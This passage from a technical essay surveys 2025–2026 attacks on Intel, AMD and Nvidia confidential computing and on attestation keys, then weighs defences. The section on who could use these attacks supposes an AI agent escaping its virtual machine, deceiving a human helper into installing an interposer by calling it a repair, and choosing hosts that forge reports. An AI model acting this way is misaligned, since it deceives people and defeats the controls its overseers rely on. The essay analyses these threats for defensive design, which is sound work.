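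These weaknesses exist because the manufacturers gave up two protections to make a larger protected memory practical. SGX on personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes, while the server versions protect up to a terabyte. The server versions always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. They also lack freshness, meaning the processor can't detect whether memory holds the latest value or an old one. TEE.fail exploits the first weakness and DDRop the second. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

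Even specialists have overestimated the protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) states that the hardware detects an attacker who replays old memory contents, but DDRop showed a month later that Intel TDX does not detect this attack.

In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could read another customer's virtual machine without leaving any sign of tampering. An optional, stronger mode prevents this, but in both modes they could start a virtual machine with a back door and make the processor sign a report identifying it as an approved one.

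### Control of the host and flaws in firmware

Manufacturers promise that confidential virtual machines will withstand a malicious host. In 2026, researchers published several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that break this promise using only software.

StackWarp, an AMD processor flaw disclosed in January 2026, lets whoever controls the host run their own code inside a protected virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that an attacker could also recover a private signing key. AMD released fixes for its main server processors in July and October 2025. The researchers advise operators with sensitive workloads to consider turning off hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once. Turning it off reduces the amount of work a server can do.

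An attacker who also controls the firmware that starts the host could use Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April. It worked every time in their tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The researchers could read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10 and describes only a risk to integrity, which seems too mild for an attack that also exposes data. In September, *Mior* (2026) reported the same results by a related route, so fixing the first flaw had evidently not secured the whole mechanism.

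Firmware can also expose the secret on which attestation depends. AMD tries to limit the damage by giving each firmware version a different signing key. In simplified form, every processor has a root secret $s_{255}$, and it computes the secret for each lower version with a hash function:

$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v).$$

Version 8 of the firmware receives only $s_8$. A thief who breaks into version 8 can compute $s_7$ and $s_6$ but not $s_9$, because nobody can feasibly reverse the hash. Once the hospital updates its machine to version 9 and refuses reports from older versions, the stolen secret is useless.

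In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted $s_{255}$ itself from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. This let them forge reports for every firmware version, including future ones. The attack required control of the host's software and the ability to install old firmware, but no physical access.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than one opened machine

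Someone who breaks into one protected machine gets its data and keys. If that machine shares a secret with others, the damage can spread to them. Chuang and colleagues took a key from one computer in Secret, a blockchain network that promises confidentiality, and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network.

An attestation key is more dangerous because it can vouch for software that isn't running anywhere. Suppose a thief has an attestation key $k$ and wants the hospital's records key. The thief contacts the key server, receives its challenge $c$, and signs a report on an ordinary laptop:

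$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k(m^*, c, H(pk)).$$

Here $m^*$ is the measurement of the approved software, which the thief has copied, and $pk$ is the thief's own public key. The report passes all of the server's checks, so the server encrypts the records key for the thief. The thief can repeat this with any other server that trusts the same manufacturer. *πCreds* (2026) concludes that stealing such a key completely invalidates the guarantees of attestation.

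The key that Chuang and colleagues took was even more useful than $k$. Intel processors use it to certify the keys that sign reports, so the researchers could create their own signing keys.

Chuang and colleagues also undermined Nvidia's protection for graphics processors (GPUs). A customer who wants to run a model privately checks two reports, one from the Intel processor and one from the GPU. The researchers forged the Intel report and borrowed a genuine GPU report from another computer. Together, the two reports passed Nvidia's attestation while the work ran without protection. The researchers did not have to break into the GPU, because the customer relied on the Intel report to show that the GPU belonged to a protected machine.

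### What the manufacturers cover

Intel and AMD promise to protect confidential machines only against software attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists three recent generations of Xeon server processors as affected and maintains that physical attacks like this one are out of scope. AMD plans no fix for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies also placed the DDRop attack outside their threat models.

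AMD does sometimes fix flaws that require physical access. It fixed one in December 2025, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls the fix an additional layer of defence. That flaw was in firmware, which AMD can update.

AMD generally repairs flaws that a malicious host can exploit. But when Shen and Qin reported their attack, an AMD expert saw no need for action because it began with a flaw the company had already disclosed. This is a weak reason, since AMD can't change the code containing that flaw after manufacture, and an attacker who controls the host can reinstall the old firmware.

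Chuang and colleagues give the positions of Intel and AMD but none for Nvidia. Nvidia probably couldn't solve the problem alone, because its guarantee depends on a report from another company's processor.

New hardware may eventually help. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes chips with a layer of sensors that detects physical attacks and stops the chip from starting. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and says the chips are not tamper-proof. They are designed for uses such as defence and industrial systems and are not general-purpose server processors. The sensors protect the chip itself, but interposers attack the connection between the chip and its memory.

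### Who could use these attacks

If the hospital's agent runs in a guarded data centre, it can't fit an interposer. It would first have to escape from its virtual machine into the host, and then find a software attack that still worked. On an AMD server without the latest fixes, it might get into an enforcer's confidential machine this way. Airlock is meant to withstand an agent that takes over the host, but anyone who adapts it to AMD processors would have to keep up with flaws like Fabricked. (Airlock itself uses Arm's technology, which these attacks did not target.)

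An agent is much more dangerous with a human helper, because DDRop requires one brief visit to install the interposer and the rest of the attack happens in software. The helper may not know what the interposer does, since the agent could describe the visit as a repair. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, contractors and people in the supply chain among those who could gain access.

The agent could also supply expertise. In TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, a researcher says she had GPT-6 Astra design the circuit board for a different hardware attack.

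An agent that chooses its own hosting can look for a company that doesn't guard its servers, or one that has a stolen attestation key. Chuang and colleagues found that many blockchain services accept any computer with a valid attestation report, wherever it is. But the hosting company could also take the key to the agent's wallet.

The deployer, who owns the machine, has administrator rights, physical access and plenty of time. A company that advertises a guardrail could use a stolen Intel key to forge proof that the guardrail ran. It could also extract the keys to locked parts of a model from the protected memory meant to hide them.

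Usage limits built into a processor face the same adversary. The researcher who used GPT-6 Astra restored memory and computing power that Nvidia had disabled on a 2021 card, increasing its usable memory from 8 to 80 gigabytes. Nvidia had disabled them for commercial reasons, and a circuit designed to enforce safety licences might resist tampering better. Still, her work suggests that an owner with physical access to the card can undo limits that software can't change.

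The hospital's guarantees would hold up as follows:

| Guarantee | Agent in a guarded data centre | Agent with a helper | Agent that chooses its host | Deployer who wants the limits gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved software receives a key | Survives unless the agent controls the host and finds an unfixed flaw | Fails if the helper can open the server | Fails if the host can forge reports | Fails if the deployer can forge reports |
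| A second confidential machine restricts the agent | Survives under the same conditions | Fails if the helper can open the server | Fails, because the agent can rent a machine without one | Fails, because the deployer can remove it |
| Other systems demand a valid password or signature | Survives | Survives unless the helper can also reach those systems | Survives | Survives on systems the deployer doesn't run |
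| Encrypted data stays closed without a key | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

If the hospital's key server hands out the necessary keys and passwords in return for an attestation report, a forged report can defeat the last two guarantees too.

### Defences and their costs

**Controlled premises.** Locked racks, cameras and a rule that two people must be present make it harder to install an interposer. These measures cost money, take staff time and don't stop someone from tampering with a server before delivery. A hospital that rents its servers has to trust the cloud company's guards and technicians, even though it may have chosen confidential computing to avoid trusting the company at all.

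**Proof of location.** The hospital can require evidence that a machine is in a known data centre. Chuang and colleagues also describe a stricter method, in which the key server accepts reports only from a list of processors that the hospital knows are in a secure place. A key stolen from any other processor is useless. This seems the best protection for a hospital with a few servers of its own. The hospital has to update the list whenever it replaces a server, and a cloud company that moves virtual machines between computers may not be able to support this method. The defence fails if someone attacks a processor on the list.

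Ordinary attestation does not provide this protection. Muhammad Usama Sardar and colleagues at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection, and all seven failed, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. A customer could check a genuine server and then send data to a malicious one, because the protocol verified the server's software but not its location. The attack affected real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

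**Revocation of keys.** A verifier can stop accepting a stolen attestation key once the theft is known, but the theft may go unnoticed because a forged report looks the same as a genuine one and the thief has no reason to reveal it. AMD's versioning helps against a thief who has the secret for an old version, but not against one who has the root secret. The hospital could refuse all reports from EPYC Milan processors, but it would then have to replace any it owns.

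**Several vendors' hardware.** The hospital could run one signing server on an Intel processor and another on AMD, and have the ward computers require signatures from both. StackWarp and Fabricked would then compromise only one of the two. If an attacker had an independent 1% chance of breaking into each server, the chance of breaking into both would be 0.01%. Physical attacks are not independent, however, because TEE.fail and DDRop affect both companies' products and one helper might have access to both servers. The hospital would also have to pay for and maintain two systems, and a fault in either would stop all releases.

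**Short-lived secrets.** A thief has little time to use a password that expires after a minute, but the agent then needs a constant network connection to work. Short lifetimes offer little protection against a stolen attestation key, because the thief can forge a new report every minute and get a new password each time. They work better when combined with a list of accepted processors. If the hospital finds an interposer in one of its servers, it can remove that server's processor from the list, and the thief's access ends when the last password expires.
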